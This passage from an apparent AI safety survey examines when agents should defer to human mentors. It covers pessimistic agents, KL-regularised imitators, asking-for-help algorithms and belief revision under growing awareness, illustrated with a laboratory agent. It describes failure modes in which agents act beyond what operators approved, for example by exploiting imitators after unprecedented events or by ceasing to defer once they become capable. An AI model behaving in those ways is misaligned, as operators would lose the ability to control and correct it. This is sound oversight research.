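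Designers could give the agent a much larger class, but it may then need many more answers to be certain. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives an example in which exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive. A KWIK learner may have to see 2ⁿ − 1 of them before it is sure which one is positive. If the inputs are combinations of 20 switches in the laboratory and one combination causes an explosion, the agent may need 1,048,575 answers. A learner that is allowed mistakes could assume that every combination is safe and be wrong only once, when it sets off the explosion.

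The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* describes a version with 100 experts that predict probabilities. The learner answers when the predictions of all the experts with a good record are within a small margin of one another. Otherwise, it asks a person and scores the experts on the answer. According to the post, it is hard to prove that this kind of learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Designers who want the learner to ask few questions therefore have a reason to keep the class of predictors small, which makes it more likely to omit the true rule.

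### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can consider infinitely many world models. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights as it observes the world. It then collects the most probable models until their weights add up to more than a fraction β, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because the agent also considers less probable models.

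To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that this mentor would earn in this world. The agent defers if that reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the next action instead of reviewing the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on a mentor to step in, because people may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry one out themselves.

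Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. The second result follows from the first, since the agent has less to gain from the mentor as its own plans improve. Cohen and Hutter regret that they could prove only what happens in the limit, not how long it takes, and the agent might go on asking forever at an ever lower rate. The first part of the deferral rule also depends on reward rather than familiarity. If the laboratory agent is rewarded for yield and gets excellent yields on its own, that part gives it little reason to consult its operators, even if they care about who signed for the materials.

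The protection against unfamiliar actions comes from the second part, through a theorem about unprecedented events. For a suitable event *E*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the weight the agent initially gave to the true world model. The proof uses an altered copy of that model, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number *c* is the copy's initial weight divided by *w*. Observations made before *E* happens don't change this ratio, because both models predict them equally well. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the copy among the models it considers. Any plan that immediately causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan, or defers if no other plan has a positive value.

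Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. To be 99 per cent sure that the agent won't cause *E*, designers need 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, so that the true model gains weight before the agent acts alone. If this raised *w* to 0.5, designers could let 1 − β be fifty times larger.

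### Which events the theorem covers

The theorem is useful because nobody has to describe *E* to the agent. An agent could avoid being the first to use ricin even if its designers never thought of ricin. But β has to be high enough for the particular event, and no single value covers every event. If the initial weights halve with every extra bit in a model's program, *c* is about one in a thousand for an event that takes 10 bits to describe and about one in 10³⁰ for an event that takes 100. Since every action is new under some description, the agent in effect uses the length of the description to decide which kinds of newness matter. It might defer at its millionth step, because "the millionth step" is a short description of something that has never happened.

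The agent must also be able to recognise *E* from its record of actions, observations and rewards, with limited computation. If two reagent bottles have produced identical records, no event in the theorem's sense can distinguish them, even if only one contains carbon-14.

The theorem no longer protects against *E* once *E* has happened. After the operators have used the agent to order one reactor, "orders a reactor" has a precedent. "Orders a second reactor" is still unprecedented, but its description is longer, so the theorem may need a higher β to cover it.

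The mentor can also complete an event that the agent has nearly brought about. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, though one earns a reward of 1 and the other ½. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer will therefore eventually become 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. If the theorem covers this event and β is high enough, the mentor will probably make the choice that convinces the observer, but that choice will be enough only because of the agent's earlier ones. In the laboratory, the agent could similarly take many permitted steps towards something new and leave the last, routine one to the operators.

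The theorem also requires that designers fix the class of models in advance and that the class contain the true model. If the true model is missing, *w* is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. If the agent replaces its class partway through, the new class may not contain the altered copy, and then nothing makes the agent avoid *E*.

Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem in theory by allowing a class so large that it includes practically every model a computer program could express. Some of those models contain indivisible atoms and others contain nuclei and electrons, so an ontology shift only moves weight from one part of the class to another. The altered copies are in the class from the start, and the theorem still applies. But they have a practical algorithm only for very simple classes. A real agent would need a smaller class, and it might have to change that class when it learned something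 its designers had not anticipated.

### Imitators after something new has happened

The altered copy that makes a pessimist cautious can make another kind of agent reckless. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined a common way of training language models. Developers first train a base model to predict what people write, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for behaving differently from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here in nats. Behaviour to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 adds about 10 nats to the divergence.

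Suppose the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of the laboratory's operators, and a new reactor arrives. Every record of the operators' behaviour predates it. The records fit the hypothesis that the operators will go on as before, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that the operators will do whatever maximises yield once the reactor arrives. The second hypothesis has the same form as the laboratory version of "grue". An open-minded imitator cannot rule it out, and gives it a weight that depends on how much longer its description is. If the description is 10 bits longer, the second hypothesis has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. An agent trained for yield can then adopt the second pattern with a one-time penalty of about 7 nats and almost no further penalty for continuing.

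Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whenever an unprecedented event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while adding only a limited amount of KL divergence. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is a small constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward function, the event and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. The limit doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how much longer the agent will run.

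More training data helps very little. As the data covers more simple events, the simplest unprecedented event may take longer to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The first few silences used much of the budget, but later ones used little because the base model by then gave them a high probability.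 Another language model rated the original teacher better than this one 89 per cent of the time.

Real teachers presumably answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence less than once in 22,000 conversations, so the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitated humans. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple policy, but the experiment did not show that policies with very high reward are generally simple, and both the model and the training were too weak to produce the full failure.

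A learned boundary based on such an imitator could look reliable in every test before the reactor arrives, but afterward it can count an action as something the operators might do merely because the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it learns from. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose the laboratory agent has two plausible models of its operators, who can use a known route or a new process.

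| Situation | Model A: known route, new process | Model B: known route, new process | Lowest values | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reactor arrives | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 10% | 10% |
| After it arrives | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 80% |

If the true model of the operators is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would, so it gives zero probability to anything they would never do. An agent trained for reward and kept close to this imitator is at least as close to the operators. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

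This imitator also asks less over time. The sum of the cubes of its probability of asking at each step is finite, even over an infinite lifetime. The expected number of questions in *T* steps therefore grows no faster than *T*^⅔, so the share of steps with a question tends to zero. In the laboratory example, the agent asks more often after the reactor arrives because its models make different predictions about what the operators will do next. If neither model's predictions had taken the reactor into account, they would have matched as before, and the agent would have asked only 10 per cent of the time.

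The guarantee again depends on realizability. A positive threshold α determines how unlikely a model can be before the agent leaves it out. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* requires α to be smaller than the initial weight of the person's true policy, so the theorem doesn't apply if the agent gave that policy no weight. The method also requires too much computation to run exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

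### Constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

An agent can also decide when to ask by measuring how far a new situation is from those in which it has already had advice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

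The first result is that any agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some worlds, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in any other section.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent faces a million situations, spread evenly, but asks only 1,000 questions. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them, so it takes around 450,000 wrong actions. Even if the average risk of catastrophe from each is only 1 in 40,000, as it can be in this construction, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each mistake in the same construction would be so much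 less dangerous that the agent would have at least a 61 per cent chance. The worst worlds therefore have more sections than the agent has questions, but fewer sections than there are situations.

That result covers the worst case, and chemistry is more orderly. Plaut and colleagues also show that an agent can ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of answers. The solvent rules have a VC dimension of 1, because some rules allow an order of 15 litres and others forbid it, but no rule allows 25 litres and forbids 15. A finite VC dimension is enough if new situations are somewhat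 spread out. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and checks some of its predictions by asking at random. It also asks when a new situation is too far from every earlier one where it needed advice and the mentor recommended the action it now predicts. The predictions and random checks limit the number of mistakes, and asking about distant situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The agent records only the mentor's answers as precedents, so it can't drift by treating its own runs as approved, as the agent that moved from 80 °C to 180 °C in steps of 5 °C did.

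### A distance that has to stay meaningful

The limit on the danger of each mistake depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe there. The left side is the difference in that probability between taking the mentor's action for *x* and taking the mentor's action for another situation, *x*′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant *L*. If *L* is 0.001 per degree, an agent at 85 °C that follows the mentor's advice for 80 °C changes its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005.

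The proof measures the distance by representing each situation as a point in space, an arrangement called an embedding. A suitable embedding must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know it or the value of *L*. The agent must, however, be able to calculate how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one in its collection. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

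They give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an embedding that recorded only width might violate the assumption, but a suitable embedding would place the two spots far apart. Carbon-14 is a harder case for the laboratory agent. If the agent's description of a synthesis leaves out isotopes, a synthesis with ordinary carbon and one with carbon-14 are at distance zero, so the right side of the inequality is zero for any *L*. If advice for the first synthesis is dangerous for the second, the left side is greater than zero and the assumption fails.

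The embedding must also stay the same throughout the proof, because the agent uses a single distance to compare new situations with old ones. An ontology shift can change this distance without making the agent less safe. If every distance stays the same or grows, the inequality still holds with the old *L*, though the agent may ask more often. If no distance shrinks to less than a tenth of its old value, the inequality holds with *L* ten times larger, and the bound on the extra risk grows by the same factor. The main danger is a shift that brings together situations the old description kept far apart, as when an agent regroups procedures by yield and ignores who authorised them.

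Designers can't avoid the issue by dropping the assumption of local generalisation, because without it catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite VC dimension and situations are spread out.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The 2024 model deals only with avoiding catastrophe. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets it after a mistake. In their example, the agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", and it can't leave either. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't choose safely. They prove that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor on average, while the fraction of the time it asks for help tends to zero. The proof assumes a suitable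 policy class and local generalisation. They believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

How often the agent asks questions can fall extremely slowly. If an embedding has *n* dimensions, the bound on the number of questions in *T* steps grows roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 534,000 in ten. Ten numbers would describe a laboratory very crudely. An ontology shift that added dimensions could therefore require many more questions to keep the same guarantee. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

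Both papers also compare the agent with a mentor whose policy never changes. But operators can change their answers when a regulator restricts a solvent or when they first learn about radioactivity. The agent may then perform nearly as well as its operators would have under their old policy, even though they now want something different.

### What an ontology shift does to the guarantees

The solvent agent and the pessimistic imitator stop asking when the possibilities they can represent no longer disagree. The agents that measure distance stop when new situations are close enough to old ones, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimist stops when it expects little benefit from the mentor. None of these agents asks less merely because time has passed. All of them can start asking again after an ontology shift, but only if the shift affects the quantity that triggers their questions.

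| Assumption | What an ontology shift can do to it | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule or model is in the hypothesis class | Reveal a feature, such as purpose, that no rule in the class mentions | The KWIK learner still asks a limited number of questions, but its answers may be wrong |
| The class of world models stays fixed (Cohen and Hutter) | Make the agent replace its models and lose the altered copies that predicted zero reward | None for the new class until someone proves it again; an ideal class that already includes every ontology keeps the full guarantee |
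| The agent can recognise the event from its record | Show that events with identical records differ in a way that matters | Protection only against events that the record can distinguish |
| The set of plausible models includes the true model of the operators (Cohen and colleagues) | Introduce situations that every model in the set treats in the same wrong way | The agent still asks when its models disagree, but may take actions that the operators never would |
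| Distance limits the harm from using old advice (both papers by Plaut and colleagues) | Move situations that need different actions close together | The old bound if no distance shrinks, a weaker one if distances shrink by a limited factor, and none if different situations merge |
| The mentor's policy stays the same | Give the operators a reason to change their answers | A comparison with what the operators used to want |

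## What new concepts do to an agent's uncertainty

The proofs that an agent can safely ask less and less assume its hypothesis class is fixed in advance, so they don't cover an agent that acquires a concept none of its rules could mention. A new concept can make the agent ask more often, because it lets the agent form more rules, which may disagree about what to do. It can also remove disagreement by helping the agent predict better and use evidence it couldn't interpret before, so that the agent asks less.

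### More rules, more evidence

The laboratory agent that orders solvent shows both effects. It started with four possible limits, asked two questions and ended with one rule, a limit of 20 litres for any purpose. Suppose it now learns to distinguish accepted syntheses from new processes. A rule can then set one limit for accepted syntheses (10, 20, 30 or 40 litres) and another for new processes (0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 litres), so there are 20 possible rules.

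Both of the agent's earlier questions were about accepted syntheses. If the agent can tell this from its records, the answers still fix the first limit at 20 litres but leave the second open, so five rules fit the answers. If it can't tell from its records what the orders were for, either answer might have been about a new process, and 14 rules fit.

| What the agent knows | Rules that fit | 18 litres for an accepted synthesis | 12 litres for a new process |
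|---|---|---|---|
| It has no concept of purpose | 1 | Orders | Orders |
| It has the concept, and its records show the purpose of past orders | 5 | Orders | Asks |
| It has the concept, but its records don't show the purpose | 14 | Asks | Asks |
| Its records show the purpose, and it finds an old email in which the operators refused 5 litres for a new process | 1 | Orders | Drops the order |

If the agent's records are good, the new concept calls into question only the permission that the operators never gave, but if they are poor, the agent also loses a permission it had. The email safely removes the disagreement without another question because it contains an answer from the operators.

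An agent may need a lot of evidence to resolve the uncertainty that a new concept adds. If it considers every possible rule over a set of yes-or-no features, each new feature doubles the number of cases and squares the number of rules. Three features give 8 cases and 256 rules, and four give 16 cases and 65,536 rules. An agent that had answers for all 8 cases before the fourth feature was added now has answers for only half of the 16.

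But more rules lead to more questions only if the agent gives the new rules enough probability. Suppose it thinks there is just a 10 per cent chance that purpose matters at all, because the simpler rule has worked so far. If it acts whenever it is at least 85 per cent confident, it will order the 12 litres for the new process without asking.

### Keeping the old odds

Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a fixed set of possibilities and rules some of them out. It has no instruction for an agent that thinks of a new one. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that probability should move to the new possibilities from the old ones in proportion, so that the old ones keep the same odds against one another. If *P* is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and *P*⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two incompatible old possibilities *A* and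 *B* that both had some probability:

*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*)

In Karni and Vierø's framework, a state of the world specifies the consequence of every available action. An agent with two synthetic routes, each of which may succeed or fail, has 2² = 4 possible states. If it discovers a third consequence, such as toxic vapour, it has 3² = 9, of which five are new. If it instead discovers a third route, it has 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

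An agent that already knows about an action and a consequence can also discover a link between them. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it had not occurred to them that the bowls could contribute to the disease.

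Suppose a flask turns cloudy during an accepted synthesis. The laboratory agent gives a 90 per cent chance to a harmless solid and 10 per cent to contamination. It asks before continuing only if the chance of a harmless cause is below 85 per cent, so it continues without asking. Then it learns that a side reaction could also cloud the flask, and gives that a 10 per cent chance. The two old explanations share the remaining 90 per cent at the old odds of 9 to 1, which leaves 81 per cent for the harmless solid and 9 per cent for contamination. Because 81 per cent is below the threshold, the agent now asks.

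If the new possibilities receive probability *q*, an old probability *p* becomes *p*(1 − *q*). With a threshold of 85 per cent, the agent must ask about a permission that rested on 90 per cent confidence once *q* exceeds about 5.6 per cent. For a permission that rested on 99 per cent confidence, *q* must exceed about 14.1 per cent. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the odds between old possibilities but not *q*, so adopting it doesn't determine whether the agent will ask.

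A discovery can also remove possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that a new consequence can rule out states the agent previously thought possible. If the agent learned about the side reaction and also that contamination could not have clouded this flask, it might become more confident than before and ask less.

### Discoveries that change the odds

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept that keeping the relative odds of the old possibilities may be right when a new possibility is just one more rival to them. They deny that rationality always requires this, because a new possibility can also be relevant to how the old ones compare. In one of their examples, a man whose partner said she was working late sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another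 friend then suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although he was already aware of both possibilities.

An agent's odds can change even when it only divides old possibilities more finely. In another example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone expects a foreign film to be either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language may be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and easy language suggests a thriller. The person therefore raises the odds of a thriller relative to a comedy without having observed anything new.

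The laboratory agent could reason in the same way about its cloudy flask. Suppose it still knows only two causes, but realises for the first time that a reagent may be fresh or old. Based on what it knows about the supplier, it estimates an 80 per cent chance that this bottle is old. It expects a harmless solid 70 per cent of the time with old reagent and 95 per cent with fresh, so the overall chance of a harmless solid is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75 per cent. The agent asks because this is below the threshold.

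Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could reply that the person in the cinema example should have expected a thriller all along and has merely corrected sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty. Defenders could also split the change into two steps, in which the person's awareness first grows without changing the odds, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because nothing happens at that point for the person to learn from.

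A third reply is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the surprise party is a possibility, so the odds between the original propositions never changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. It would also be awkward for the laboratory agent if "this is an accepted synthesis" became a different proposition with every new concept. The operators' approvals would then all concern old propositions, and the agent would need a further reason to apply any of them to the new ones.

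Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for an agent whose awareness grows. A new concept can alter how the agent understands its old ones, so the beliefs affected by the discovery can't be cleanly separated from the rest.

### The other tenant and the other tails

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two examples that no formal rule of this kind seems able to handle. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50 per cent chance of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give a 50 per cent chance to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realise there may be another tenant. If you keep all the old odds, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, which leaves the other tenant with no chance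 of being the singer. It seems more reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and raise the chance that the singer is a tenant.

In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each get 50 per cent. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Here you should keep heads at 50 per cent and divide the other half between the lion and Stonehenge. It would be absurd to keep heads and "lion" equal, because tails would then become more likely than heads merely for having two designs.

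Before the discovery, your probabilities have the same structure in the tenant and coin cases. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested that you keep the odds between two old possibilities only if the discovery is irrelevant to how they compare, and they gave a formal test of relevance. Mahtani shows that this test gives the sensible answer for the tenant but the wrong one for the coin.

The cloudy flask can follow either pattern. Contamination is the only fault the agent knows about, so it gives "contamination" and "some fault" the same 10 per cent chance. When it discovers the side reaction, how it should update depends on where the 10 per cent came from. If that figure is the rate of contamination alone, the chance of some fault should rise to include the side reaction. If it comes from laboratory records showing that one cloudy flask in ten has some fault, the chance of some fault should stay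 at 10 per cent, now divided between contamination and the side reaction.

| What the agent keeps fixed | Harmless solid | Contamination | Side reaction | With a threshold of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of harmless solid to contamination | 81% | 9% | 10% | Asks |
| Odds of harmless solid to any fault | 90% | 5% | 5% | Continues |
| Both | 90% | 10% | 0% | Continues |

Whether the discovery moves the boundary therefore depends on the agent's rule of revision. The second row is correct if the agent knows the overall rate of faults, but the third is a mistake whether or not it does. That mistake also tends to be permanent, because ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. An agent that stored only the figure of 10 per cent, without its source, cannot choose between the first two rows.

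Mahtani proposes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose neither a first-time visitor nor a close friend of a household has considered that another tenant might live there. On discovering one, the visitor is mildly surprised, while the friend is astonished. On this account, their hidden attitudes determine how their beliefs should change. Mahtani doesn't try to extend the account to radically new concepts, which limits its use for ontology shifts. An agent that already knew about side reactions but had not thought of one here might have a suitable attitude, while one that had never heard of atomic nuclei may have none.

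Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness grows in two stages, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. In the laboratory, the agent would first have to decide whether the side reaction belongs in an existing category of faults or in a separate one. It can't derive that judgement, which concerns chemistry and record-keeping, from its old probabilities.

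### An agent that learns new variables from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that discovers new variables while it learns. The motivating example is a barley farmer whose crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus caused the deformity and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer had no concept of either, and would probably not have discovered them just by planting more barley.

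In the main experiment, the agent faced ten randomly generated problems. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables: seven actions, seven conditions the agent could observe beforehand and seven outcomes. The agent started with one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, which included both its own trials and messages from a simulated expert. The expert knew the whole problem, never gave false advice and could introduce at most one new variable per message. It answered the agent's questions and sometimes volunteered that another action would have been better.

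The agent could tell that its concepts were incomplete when two trials matched on every variable it knew but earned different rewards. Some missing variable had to explain the difference, so the agent asked the expert what else mattered. This works because the reward in these problems depends only on the state of the world, without random variation. In a real laboratory, two apparently identical runs often give different yields by chance.

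Innes and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to add a variable to its model. They call a revision conservative if it preserves the relative likelihoods the agent has already learned. This is close to reverse Bayesianism and is unrelated to conservative concepts. The conservative agent kept its old ranking of possible causes for each outcome, gave any new variable a 10 per cent chance of being a further cause, and gave its past experience the weight of about 20 trials. The non-conservative agent returned to its initial assumptions whenever it learned of a new variable.

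An agent's final policy error is the average reward it would lose by following its own policy instead of the best one. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The reported errors are averages over 100 runs, for the problems on which the conservative agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Error on the best problem | Error on the worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
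| Conservative | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Non-conservative | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The conservative agent, which preserved its old beliefs, clearly learned better final policies than the agent that did not, but on the best problem the two earned almost the same total reward during learning (70,043 versus 70,079). The conservative agent also learned more variables, 19 on average versus 17. Keeping old beliefs does not necessarily make an agent ask less, because firmer beliefs more often left some variable with no plausible effect, which prompted the agent to ask the expert what that variable influenced.

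More advice was not always better. When the expert interrupted at almost every mistake, the agent improved faster at first, but its total reward on the best problem fell to 48,726, partly because each message replaced a trial.

This was an early experiment, and its agent did not need permission for anything. It chose a random action 30 per cent of the time, which would be unacceptable in a laboratory where one action could cause a disaster. The agent only gained new variables, so it never had to replace a concept, as an ontology shift may require. Innes and colleagues treated single decisions as a first step and left sequences of decisions, fallible experts and conversation in ordinary language to later work.

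### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that asks only when its hypotheses disagree will stay silent if they are all wrong in the same way. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training photos showed Soviet tanks only on sunny days and American tanks only on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A learner that considered both tank type and brightness would ask about an American tank in bright sunshine, while one that could represent only brightness would confidently call it Soviet.

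An agent can even become more confident in its best hypothesis while that hypothesis predicts the data badly. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely, one predicting that the operators will complain about 1 per cent of orders and the other predicting 2 per cent. If the operators complain about 20 of the first 100 orders, the evidence favours the second model by about 465,000 to 1, so the agent becomes almost certain of it. Yet if that model were true, the chance of 20 or more complaints would be about one in 80 trillion. The agent can discover this poor fit only by checking its best model against the data as well as comparing it with the other model.

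Taylor and colleagues say that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well and flag the affected predictions. They cite one attempt, the "agnostic" version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári (2011), which handles some cases where no hypothesis is correct. But even if every hypothesis is a simple linear rule, the number of answers the learner needs from people may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it doubled with each dimension, for example, 10 dimensions would require 1,024 answers and 20 would require 1,048,576. New concepts add dimensions, so an agent would need more answers as its world model expanded, which is when it would most need the protection.

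The agent could instead reserve some probability for "something else". Steele and Stefánsson list several philosophers and economists who do this. If the laboratory agent had reserved 10 per cent before it knew about the side reaction, it would have given the harmless solid only 81 per cent and asked about the cloudy flask straight away. But the agent can't derive definite predictions from "something else", so observations do little to help it decide how much to reserve. Too small a reserve doesn't affect when the agent asks, and with this threshold any reserve above 15 per cent makes it ask about everything.

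### When to reopen a permission

An agent has good reason to reopen a permission if a new concept divides cases that the permission treated alike and all the approved examples fall on one side. Every approved synthesis used natural carbon, so an agent that learns about isotopes should still treat those syntheses as approved but ask whether it may use enriched carbon-14. If the approved examples fall on both sides, the agent has less reason to ask, though the operators may not have known about the difference either. A newly discovered link can be a reason to ask even if the new case matches the approved ones in every respect, as it would have been for the bowls of water in Panama. A change of encoding alone is not a reason to ask, and neither is a new type of fault that falls within a known overall rate.

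To apply these tests, the agent needs records detailed enough to sort old cases by a concept that nobody had at the time. The agent that Innes and colleagues built could not look up past values of a variable it had just discovered. A laboratory can do better if it keeps order forms, spectra and samples as well as the agent's summaries of them.

Some gaps in an agent's concepts produce no internal signal, however good the records are. In one run of the barley problem, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy without discovering the variables for weeds and infestation. It linked the number of insects directly to the yield, and its rewards gave it little reason to look further. If the operators had wanted it to ask before any action that risked an infestation, it would not have known when to ask. An expert who volunteers advice can reveal such a gap, but the laboratory's operators can do this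 only if they see what the agent does without asking them.

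## The difference between predicting an action's effects and having permission for it

The laboratory agent can use chemistry to predict what a new process will do, but only its operators can give it permission to use the process. The word "familiar" blurs this difference because it has at least four meanings. Suppose the agent has never run a catalytic process and at first cannot predict the result. It then gets much better at simulating reactions and can predict the yield, heat and by-products to within 1 per cent.

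| Meaning of "familiar" | What it depends on | Is the catalytic process familiar after the capability gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confidently predicts the outcome | The agent's world model | Yes |
| The agent has done similar things | The agent's own history | No |
| The operators have approved similar things | The operators' past answers | No |
| The operators understand the action | The operators' knowledge | No |

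The capability gain directly changes only the agent's predictions. It may indirectly change other things, for instance if the agent explains the process to its operators, or if new concepts change which past runs it considers similar. But what the operators have approved stays the same.

An action can also be familiar in the other ways without being predictable. For example, the operators may have given the agent permission to run an old synthesis even though nobody knows why it works and its yield is different every time.

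*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, illustrates the difference with a doctor and a patient who is bedridden but alert. The doctor is confident that the patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but the law requires her to get his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She has to accept his answer even if she is sure he is choosing wrongly. She also wouldn't have his consent just because she correctly predicted he would say yes. Likewise, operators have not authorized an order just because they would have signed it if the agent had asked.

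### An argument that capability ends deferring

If an agent asks its operators only to find out something it doesn't know, it has less reason to ask as it learns more. The worry about capability rests on three premises:

1. The agent defers only when it is uncertain whether its operators would want an action.
2. Capability gains reduce that uncertainty for most actions.
3. The agent can be confident about what its operators want and still be wrong.

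If all three are true, a capable enough agent stops deferring about most actions, including some that its operators would have refused. This can happen without an ontology shift, as long as the agent becomes good enough at chemistry and at predicting people.

### What an answer is worth

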